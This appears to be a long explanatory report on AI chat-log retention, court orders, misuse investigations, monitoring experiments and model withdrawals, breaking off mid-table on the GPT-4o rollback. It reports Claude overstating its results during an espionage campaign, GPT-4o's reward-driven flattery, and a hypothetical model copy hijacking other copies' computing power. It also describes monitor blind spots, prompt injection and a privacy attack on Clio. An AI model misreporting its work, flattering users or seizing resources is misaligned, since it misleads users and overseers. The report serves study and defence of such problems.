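The court excluded Enterprise customers from the order, although OpenAI had stored their conversations. The order also didn't affect ZDR customers' prompts and answers, because OpenAI had no stored copies to preserve and was required only to stop deleting logs, not to start creating them. ZDR gives less protection where one of its exceptions applies, since a court could order OpenAI to preserve an uploaded file or a flagged image like any other record.

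On 3 June, OpenAI took its objection to Sidney Stein, the district judge above Wang (OpenAI, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, 2025). Stein rejected it on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he said it was a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

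The two sides later agreed to end the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI had to keep most of the data it had already saved. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, explain that the agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also required OpenAI to keep preserving data from accounts listed in an appendix.

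In October 2025 OpenAI said it still held some user data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could see. The April data presumably survived because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so some chats deleted in mid-April were still on its systems when the court's order arrived. OpenAI's usual promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days also covered chats deleted that June, but the order took priority.

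The case also affects how providers build their systems. OpenAI told the court that complying posed many practical and engineering challenges. Maatman and colleagues, lawyers at Duane Morris, advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. A provider that can only turn deletion on or off for everyone would find it hard to offer a court a narrower option than keeping all users' data.

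### The demand for 20 million conversations

A duty to preserve records does not by itself let the other side read them. In July 2025 the news organisations filed a motion to obtain a sample of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these conversations in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The disputed sample contained 20 million, at most about one in a thousand of those kept.

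OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. The news organisations wanted all 20 million so they could study how ChatGPT produces its answers. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after removing details that identified users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not explained how disclosure would endanger users' privacy when a protective order already restricted use of the material. On 2 December she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

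Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under this lenient test, a district judge does not weigh the evidence afresh, so the ruling establishes that Wang's balance between privacy and relevance was acceptable, but not that it was the only acceptable one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that Stein also rejected OpenAI's argument that it should be allowed to search the sample first.

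Removing names and account details does not make every conversation anonymous. Someone who tells ChatGPT about their employer, their town and a rare illness may still be recognisable to a reader who knows them. The protective order limits who can read the sample and what they can do with it, but the users whose conversations were included had no practical way to object.

### Warrants and leaks

Police and other agencies can demand conversations too. In the United States, they generally need a search warrant to get the text of stored messages, while a subpoena can be enough for account details. In its contract with business customers, OpenAI promises to tell them when a law-enforcement authority makes a legally binding request for their data, unless the law forbids it.

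Forbes reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and had handed over information from 132 accounts. These published numbers are small, but they are a poor measure of how much text the agencies obtained, because one account can hold years of conversations.

The same Forbes article described what it called the first known US warrant for ChatGPT user data. Federal agents were investigating the administrator of a child abuse website, who had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some of his prompts with the agent. The investigators asked OpenAI for information about whoever had typed those prompts. Identifying a person from a prompt in this way requires the provider to still have the text or a record derived from it.

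Stored conversations can also leak. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, about three weeks earlier, so a 30-day retention limit would not have deleted any of them. A short retention period limits how much a leak can expose, but recent conversations remain at risk.

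### European duties to delete and to keep

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long a company that serves European users may store personal data, while the AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping certain logs.

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Store personal data no longer than its purpose requires (Article 5); delete it on request in certain cases (Article 17) | Build high-risk systems so that they record events automatically (Article 12); keep those logs (Articles 19 and 26) |
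| Whom it binds | Organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, with some duties for companies that process it for them | Providers of high-risk systems (Articles 12 and 19) and organisations that use them (Article 26) |
| Period | No fixed number | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Start | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

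The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. In July 2026, an amending law postponed both dates.

These articles apply to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model is not one merely because it is powerful, so they do not directly require OpenAI or Anthropic to keep every chat. If the insurer bought a program that uses a hosted model to price life insurance, which is one of the listed uses, the program's maker would be the provider under Articles 12 and 19. The insurer would be the user, or "deployer", under Article 26. Each would have to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. The model developer's own API log, which is deleted after 30 days, would not meet that requirement.

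The six-month minimum for keeping logs does not necessarily require companies to keep conversations that long. Article 12 requires systems to log events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. It specifies what the log must contain only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, whose logs must include the input that led to a match. For most other uses, a company could plausibly keep the time, the model version and the decision for six months and delete the prompt sooner. The six-month minimum also does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise.

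Under the GDPR, whoever decides how personal data is used must answer requests to delete it. OpenAI's contract with API customers gives that role to the customer. If an insurer uses the API and one of its policyholders asks OpenAI to delete their data, OpenAI passes the request to the insurer and does not answer it without the insurer's authorisation. For a consumer's ChatGPT account, OpenAI has to deal with the request itself.

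A company may refuse a deletion request if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. The New York order came from a US court, so it did not create a duty under EU law, although OpenAI might have argued that it needed the records for the lawsuit. When asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it was taking steps to comply because it had to follow the law. The later exclusion of European conversations reduced the conflict, but the order had contained no such exception during the summer.

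### Arguments over the length of retention

Supporters of short retention point out that nobody can steal or demand a record that no longer exists. In the New York case, for example, OpenAI had no prompts or answers to preserve from customers with ZDR. Companies that keep records longer can reply that they restrict access, as OpenAI did when it barred most of its staff from the preserved chats. Such restrictions help against curious employees but offer less protection against a court, which can order the company to disclose the records, or against a mistake like the one at DeepSeek.

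Privacy also affects what people are willing to ask. A user may consult a chatbot about an illness or a divorce because they expect they can delete the conversation. OpenAI made a similar argument in court, though as a defendant it also had an interest in giving the plaintiffs less evidence. Wang answered that deletion can serve the people who have most to hide. The paywall user she imagined is a problem for any investigator who has only the surviving records, but a rule aimed at that user also preserved everyone else's deleted chats.

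Longer retention is most useful against slow misuse, such as an attack that lasts several months. Providers can limit the effect on other users by keeping only suspicious text for longer. Anthropic keeps such text for two years and Google Cloud for 90 days. This works only if a classifier flags the text before the ordinary record expires, which is hard when each request looks harmless on its own.

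Records can also protect users. Someone who loses an account because a classifier made a mistake, or pays more for insurance because a model did, may need the original exchange to prove the error. Customers can keep their own copies, and in August 2026 providers began to design safety monitoring around customer-held records. But a person affected by an insurer's decision is usually not the AI provider's customer, and depends on a company that has little reason to preserve evidence against itself. The AI Act's six-month minimum addresses that problem for high-risk systems.

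The companies' retention policies give reasons for storing data but no evidence for the specific number of days. Google keeps a temporary Gemini chat for 72 hours and a Gemini API request for 55 days, and cites safety for both. A provider could supply some of that evidence by publishing the age of the records its investigators relied on. Thirty days would be hard to justify if almost all of those records were less than a week old, but too short if investigators often found that a record they needed had just expired.

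## 2024 to early 2026: what investigators found in retained records

Anthropic and OpenAI have described a few investigations that relied on stored conversations. In one, Anthropic traced a hacking campaign, but only after the hackers had broken into several organisations. In another, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over violent content without telling the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

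### From a flag to a ban

An investigation often begins when a classifier flags an account. At OpenAI, a person may then review the account and decide whether the user broke the usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police, according to a letter from the company's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). A reviewer can therefore ban someone without telling anyone outside the company.

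One account may be part of a larger operation, so investigators look for other accounts that behave similarly. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write search-engine spam. A single request for an article about garden furniture would not look like abuse, but hundreds of similar requests from new accounts might. Anthropic banned the network.

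Investigators then have to work out what the accounts did. An AI agent can send thousands of requests in one operation, too many for a person to read quickly, so Anthropic's investigators use Claude to help analyse the records. They still need the original text, because a model can misread a conversation and a reviewer can only catch that by checking what the user wrote.

Finally, the provider bans the accounts and may warn victims or the authorities. Metadata might show that an account was unusually busy one night, but the provider would probably need the prompts and tool results to learn which company the user was attacking.

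### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

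The group presented its work as defensive security testing, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic says the activity was eventually detected because it was sustained, but does not say which classifier flagged it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

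Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It drew three main findings from its records:

- Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak it carried out several operations per second, far faster than a person could direct. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.
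- Claude analysed stolen data. It took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting files and not explaining things to a person.
- Claude made mistakes. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery.

Metadata could have supported much of the first two findings, but investigators needed the text to discover Claude's mistakes.

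Before Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had used Claude to search one technology company's internal databases, extract data and sort the results by their value as intelligence. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams. Banning the accounts could not recover the data or shut those teams out, so the victims had to secure their own systems once they knew about the intrusion.

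Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate the detection delay or tell how far back the investigators had to read. It also does not name the victims, state how many accounts it banned or give its evidence for blaming China. It lists no technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other organisations could search for in their own logs. Outsiders cannot check the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, because only Anthropic has the records.

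### Published cases and undetected misuse

A 2025 OpenAI threat report describes people who used language models to submit fraudulent job applications. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, point out that the scheme consisted of ordinary tasks, such as drafting cover letters and answering interview questions. They argue that a provider would have needed cross-request detection to recognise it.

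Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and the groups behind it, links 37 of Anthropic's group labels to the company's September 2026 misuse report. One group can control many accounts and the periods differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they suggest the public learns the details of only a small part of Anthropic's enforcement.

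Nobody knows how much misuse goes undetected. If GTG-1002 had stopped before its activity triggered detection, Anthropic might have had no case to report. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or more mistakes. A provider could learn more by planting simulated attacks in its own traffic and publishing the share its monitors catch.

Monitoring can also leave some traffic uncovered. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lack of flags from those conversations is not evidence that they were harmless.

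### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the victims were pupils at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its abuse-detection systems flagged it for "furtherance of violent activities" (Associated Press, *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026).

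OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) at the time but decided against it. O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which its rules required for a referral. 24tv.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing the Guardian, reports that safety staff recommended a referral and the company's leaders rejected it. O'Leary's letter does not mention this recommendation, and the claim remains an allegation.

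The attacker also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police. In *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), the RCMP confirmed that OpenAI approached investigators after the shooting.

Eight months after the ban, OpenAI could still connect the attacker to the account it had closed, so it had evidently kept some record for longer than 30 days. But the police could not have learned anything from a record unless OpenAI's rules led someone to pass it on. The reviewers in June 2025 had a record and concluded that OpenAI's rule did not call for a referral.

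OpenAI has since relaxed that rule. It now recognises that someone may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

According to the letter, OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts several months earlier. If the new rule was in force before the attack, the company could have applied it to accounts it had already banned, as long as it still had the conversations. O'Leary does not say whether the company applied the rule to those accounts. Nobody knows whether the police could have prevented the attack if OpenAI had referred the account to them.

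A lower threshold would also bring more innocent people to the attention of the police. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom write violent fiction or say things in anger that they do not mean. If OpenAI wrongly referred one in 100,000 of 500 million users, police would receive 5,000 mistaken reports. Each might include conversations the user expected to stay private, and officers would have less time for real threats.

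OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier at the time, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

Officials have since disagreed with OpenAI over who may see the records. The RCMP said every company that received a request from it had complied, according to CityNews' *‘Horrifying’* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give her details of the chats. The province's privacy commissioner also asked for information about the chats and OpenAI's policies. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the commissioner's office opened an investigation in June 2026, after OpenAI did not comply, and in September ordered the company to produce the information. By 30 October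 OpenAI had asked a court to review that order.

In September the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were excerpts from the conversations, without disclosing its sources. At the time, a regulator was still trying to get information about the conversations from OpenAI.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI and Altman. According to 24tv.ua, the province wants compensation and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that may lead to violence. Victims' families and others have filed more than thirty other suits. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that on 19 November Sharma, who was about to leave office after an election defeat, urged the incoming government to continue the province's case.

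### Experiments with single requests and longer histories

The requests in the espionage and job-application cases looked ordinary when read one at a time. Researchers have run three experiments to measure how much a monitor improves when it can read more than one request or conversation.

In their 2025 study, Brown and colleagues simulated users who had each sent 10 to 400 prompts. They compared a monitor that lacked a user's wider history with one that kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts and read them together. They scored the monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful user above a harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

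In a 2026 study, Brown and colleagues tested ways to detect cyberattacks spread across several accounts. They hid 50 simulated attacks among ordinary conversations, with 10 or 100 of these for every harmful one. A standard monitor judged each conversation separately. A new monitor also grouped similar conversations from different accounts, and a language model reviewed the most suspicious groups.

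In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) created about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents. In some, the user had divided a harmful task into smaller requests. The researchers compared a monitor that read only the agent's latest message with one that read the whole conversation up to that point.

| Study | Extra material the monitor read | Result without it | Result with it | False alarms |
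|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues (2025) | The same user's earlier prompts | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.86 | Varied with the monitor's threshold |
| Brown and colleagues (2026) | Conversations from other accounts | 55% of attacks caught | 65.8% caught | 1.47% of ordinary conversations |
| Pramod and colleagues | The rest of the conversation | 78% of divided tasks caught | 96% caught | Up to 10% of harmless transcripts |

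The 2025 result depended on the model that read the history. The scores in the table are for Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms rose sharply for every monitor when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's history.

The 2026 figures in the table come from the test with 100 ordinary conversations for every harmful one. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, a provider with a million ordinary conversations a day would wrongly refuse 14,700 of them and still miss about a third of the attacks. In the test with only ten ordinary conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87% of attacks at false-alarm rates of 2.4 to 3.1%. Real misuse may be rarer than in either test, and Brown and colleagues report that the new monitor's advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows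 very large.

The new monitor could also be set to catch more attacks, but with more false alarms. In the harder test, it caught 85% of attacks while refusing 4.3% of ordinary conversations. The standard monitor refused 9% when set to catch as many. The extra checks added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic, because the language model reviewed only the most suspicious cases.

An alarm also has to come at the right time. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful but before it had completed the user's harmful goal. The monitor that read the whole conversation raised a well-timed alarm on only 17% of the divided tasks, and the best monitor they tested did so on about half. Most badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A provider that suspended users at that point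 would have very little evidence to justify the decision.

Most of the monitors also flagged 28 to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused a harmful request from the outset. The researchers count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider might still want to know about a user who repeatedly makes such requests, but it would need to treat that user differently from one who had obtained dangerous help.

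Reading more text did not help with every kind of attack. In a prompt injection, someone hides a malicious instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. The monitor that judged the intent behind the whole conversation did little better than chance on these attacks, with an AUC of 0.52. When the researchers told it to judge the agent's actions instead, it caught 99.7% of them while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

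Each approach requires different records. To check one conversation, a monitor needs the text only until the conversation ends, so a provider could in principle do this for a customer with ZDR. To check a user's history, the provider has to keep earlier prompts and recognise the same person when they return. To compare accounts, a monitor needs text from many people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Anthropic later made 30-day retention compulsory for its strongest models, partly to look for patterns across requests.

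All three experiments used simulated attacks. One AI model wrote nearly all of the transcripts used by Pramod and colleagues, who warn that good results on these transcripts do not show how a monitor would perform against a determined adversary.

### Clio and the study of conversations in aggregate

Anthropic built Clio, the tool that helped it find the spam network, so that its staff could study millions of conversations without reading them individually. Tamkin and colleagues describe how it works:

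1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
3. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

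Analysts see the remaining groups on a map and can examine any that seem suspicious. They also use Clio to watch for unexpected behaviour after a product launch and to find topics that the safety classifiers flag too often or too rarely. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they already knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions.

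These protections also limit what Clio can find. Clio discards small groups, so an analyst would not see a group that came from a single account, however dangerous the user. It is therefore better suited to finding a spam network than a lone person planning an attack. It also needs the original conversations as input, although a provider could then delete them and keep the group descriptions.

In March 2026, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) challenged Clio's privacy claims. The researchers ran a copy of Clio on their own computers with synthetic medical chats and tested whether an outsider who could add conversations to the data might learn about someone else's. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the person's medical history from up to 65% of the chats, and the recovered information was almost always correct. The success rate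 fell when Clio processed more conversations at once. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk, questioned how feasible the attack would be and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio. Annamalai and colleagues doubt these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published result. Tamkin and colleagues had considered differential privacy but found it hard to apply to detailed written descriptions. Other researchers have since built Urania, a system for studying chatbot use that offers a formal guarantee. A privacy blogger who writes as Ted had thought differential privacy might be excessive for Clio, but returned to the question after the attack appeared.

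In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let three external institutions design and run their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Stanford and Oxford each analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations, and METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed about 250,000 from Claude Code. Anthropic published the resulting group descriptions in August.

Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit, in which outside testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker who knew about a study in advance and added conversations to influence its results. They add that publishing the descriptions gives such an attacker a reason to try and a way to see the outcome.

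The pilot used only conversations from individual plans. Anthropic excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the outside researchers could not study how businesses use Claude or how the agents they build on it behave.

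## 2023 to early 2026: pausing, rolling back and withdrawing models

Banning an account works when the problem is one user, but if the model itself is at fault, the provider has to restrict or replace it for everyone. Early withdrawals were easy because few people depended on the products. Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that had turned abusive, after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that invented facts, after three days. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once many other products relied on it.

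### Deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues use the term "deployment correction" for a restriction that a developer places on a model after release. They describe five classes:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block individuals or groups; keep access only for approved users |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour, users or applications |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter answers; shorten the text the model can read at once; stop customers from retraining the model |
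| Limits on uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications; stop the model from browsing the web or calling other software |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market; cut the power; delete the model; bar its return until an independent review |

Developers can combine these measures. For example, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that if someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer should keep it running only for safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until the fault is fixed.

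Before an incident, the developer should decide which events trigger which response, write down who may order it, and train staff to carry it out. Customers who could not cope with an interruption need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The developer's contracts should also allow it to restrict the model. Otherwise a customer with a guaranteed level of service could press the developer to restore a dangerous model.

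Automatic triggers act fastest. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. But an oversensitive trigger would interrupt customers for no reason, and staff would learn to ignore it after frequent false alarms. People can weigh the evidence, but the decision may come too late if only a senior executive can make it. On Toyota's production lines, by contrast, any worker can pull a cord to stop work.

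In one hypothetical scenario, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions at 1 a.m. One running copy has been hijacking requests meant for other copies to use their computing power. When users rate more than 3% of answers unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. The security team reads the strange requests and asks customers whether they sent them. By 5 a.m. it concludes that someone or something has tampered with the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the response plan and shuts the model down.

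The team in this story needs the text of the requests to work out what went wrong. It also needs a better way to detect faults than user ratings, because only about one in ten of the faulty answers reaches a person who could rate it, and other software consumes the rest. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) likewise treats continuous logging and preset thresholds as necessary support for deployment corrections.

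By 2025 developers' own safety frameworks contained parts of this list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* named usage monitoring and special access for trusted users among its safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to quickly find and fix ways around its safeguards for models above a certain capability level. xAI, which makes Grok, went furthest towards shutdown in its *Risk Management Framework*. It said it would revoke the accounts involved in a catastrophic event, and would temporarily shut down a whole system if xAI itself judged that running it made such an event materially more likely.

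A company that withdraws a model may lose money, reputation and customers, while a less cautious competitor gains them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share the cost through a mutual insurance fund like those in shipping. Such a fund would need rules to stop members from taking more risks because other members would share their losses.

### The steps of a withdrawal

Suppose the insurer's AI agent is halfway through 500 claims when the developer finds a serious fault in the model. The developer could respond in several ways, and each would leave the agent's work in a different state.

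| Step | Who can take it | Effect on a running task | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a key | The company that issued it, or the customer | The agent fails at its next request to the model | The user opens another account or uses a stolen key |
| Disable a feature | The company that runs the feature | Steps that need the feature fail | The user connects a similar tool of their own |
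| Tighten a classifier | The company that runs the classifier | The classifier may refuse later steps | Rephrased requests get through, and harmless ones fail |
| Redirect a model name to an older version | The company that serves the model | Later steps go to the older version, which may handle them differently | The older version may have the same fault |
| Close a region | The provider, or a government acting through internet companies | Requests from the region fail | Users connect through another country |
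| Stop all computation | Whoever controls the machines | Every task ends, perhaps half-finished | People act on earlier answers or run stolen copies of the weights |

An agent usually sends the model a new request for each step, so revoking its key stops it quickly. But by then the agent may have emailed a policyholder that their claim succeeded and not yet recorded the payment. A command it started on the insurer's computers may also keep running. The developer could instead refuse only new tasks and let existing ones finish. That would avoid leaving the insurer with half-finished work, but it would also give an attacker's agent time to finish.

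Redirecting a model name affects only customers who use the alias. Customers who asked for a specific version stay on it until the operator withdraws that version too. The replacement may also fail in new ways. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a developer reduces the amount of text a model can read at once, prompts over the new limit will stop working. The insurer would want to test the older version on some completed claims before using it on the other 250.

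Partner clouds complicate all six steps. If Anthropic revokes a key for its own API, the same customer may still reach Claude through an account with Amazon. Anthropic could ask Amazon to close that account or stop serving the model, but Amazon would have to make the change itself. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers track who hosts each model and require any partner with the weights to carry out deployment corrections. They also propose a direct line between law enforcement and the companies that rent out computing power. Those companies could shut down a model even when its developer could not.

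A developer can turn a model off without deleting it. O'Brien and colleagues list destroying the model as one possible form of shutdown, but investigators might need a working copy to reproduce the fault. The developer could keep the weights offline under tight security, although someone could still steal them.

### Four restrictions compared

Four cases show how much withdrawals differ in scope and speed. An Italian regulator intervened in one. In the other three, Google, OpenAI and xAI restricted their own products, though xAI did so under pressure from several governments.

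| | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Gemini images, 2024 | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Grok images, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Privacy concerns, including a leak of chat titles | Historically inaccurate images of people | Excessive flattery and agreement | Sexualised edits of photographs of real people |
| Decision-maker | The privacy regulator; OpenAI chose to close access | Google | OpenAI | xAI and X, its social network |
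| Scope | One country | Images of people | One version of one model | First free users on X, then certain edits for everyone |
| Time to act | Within two days of the order | About three weeks after launch | Three days after full release | About two weeks after the images began to spread |
| Duration | About four weeks | About six months | Permanent for that version | No end date announced |
| Condition for return | Changes to privacy notices, users' rights and age checks | Improvement and testing by Google | None; an earlier version replaced it | None announced |

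On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, ordered a temporary limit on the processing of personal data for ChatGPT (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, 2023). This was more than three years before a US order led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Garante suspected that OpenAI was processing data unlawfully and objected that the company had no system to keep children out. WilmerHale's *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) also mentions a bug that had shown some users the titles of other people's chats.

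The order restricted data processing. ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing it, so OpenAI stopped offering the service in Italy. Sam Altman said the company would "of course defer" to the government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

OpenAI met the regulator on 5 April and then asked it to lift the order, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante's *ChatGPT*, a notice of 12 April, set out the conditions for the service's return. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, give a different legal basis for training on users' data, and let people object to that use. It also had to let people have false statements about them corrected, or deleted if they could not be corrected. Users in Italy had to declare that they were adults.

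ChatGPT returned on 28 April, when ANSA (2023) reported that OpenAI had extended some of the new information and rights to people elsewhere in Europe and beyond. One country's regulator had therefore changed the service for users in others. The lack of age checks had been one reason for the order, but the regulator did not require a working age verification system until 30 September. For up to five months after ChatGPT's return, a child could therefore use the service by giving a false age. The regulator also continued its investigation.

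In February 2024, users found that Gemini produced images such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. On 22 February, Google stopped it from generating images of people but left the rest of Gemini running. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google brought the feature back in late August with a new image model, first for paying users.

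By early 2026, Grok users on X were asking it to undress people in photographs, including women who had posted ordinary pictures of themselves. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. O'Brien and colleagues had noted that paying users are easier to identify, so the change could have helped X trace offenders. But subscribers could still make the images, and reporters found that free photo editing remained available elsewhere in Grok. British officials objected that X had turned the abuse into a premium service. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop all users from using Grok's account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Meanwhile, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok entirely.

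Google's restriction matched the fault more closely than X's first one. Even paying users could not get the inaccurate images from Google, whereas X at first limited only who could use its tool.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

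The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably favoured flattery.

OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

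Four kinds of checks could have caught the problem before release:

- Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. The results looked good, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those it required before release.
- Expert testers tried the model by hand. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and none of the testing explicitly flagged sycophancy.
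- Safety tests could block a release. They focused mainly on harm by malicious users, so a model that harmed ordinary users by agreeing with them could pass.
- In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it.

In the last of these checks, OpenAI decided whether the training had worked by looking at ratings similar to the thumbs-up ratings it had used to train the model. If users reward flattery, they will do so in both cases. The testers' unease was better evidence because they were judging the model's behaviour, not whether it had pleased them.

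OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' vague doubts. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not created a test for it that could stop a release.

The correction took five days from the start of the release:

| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
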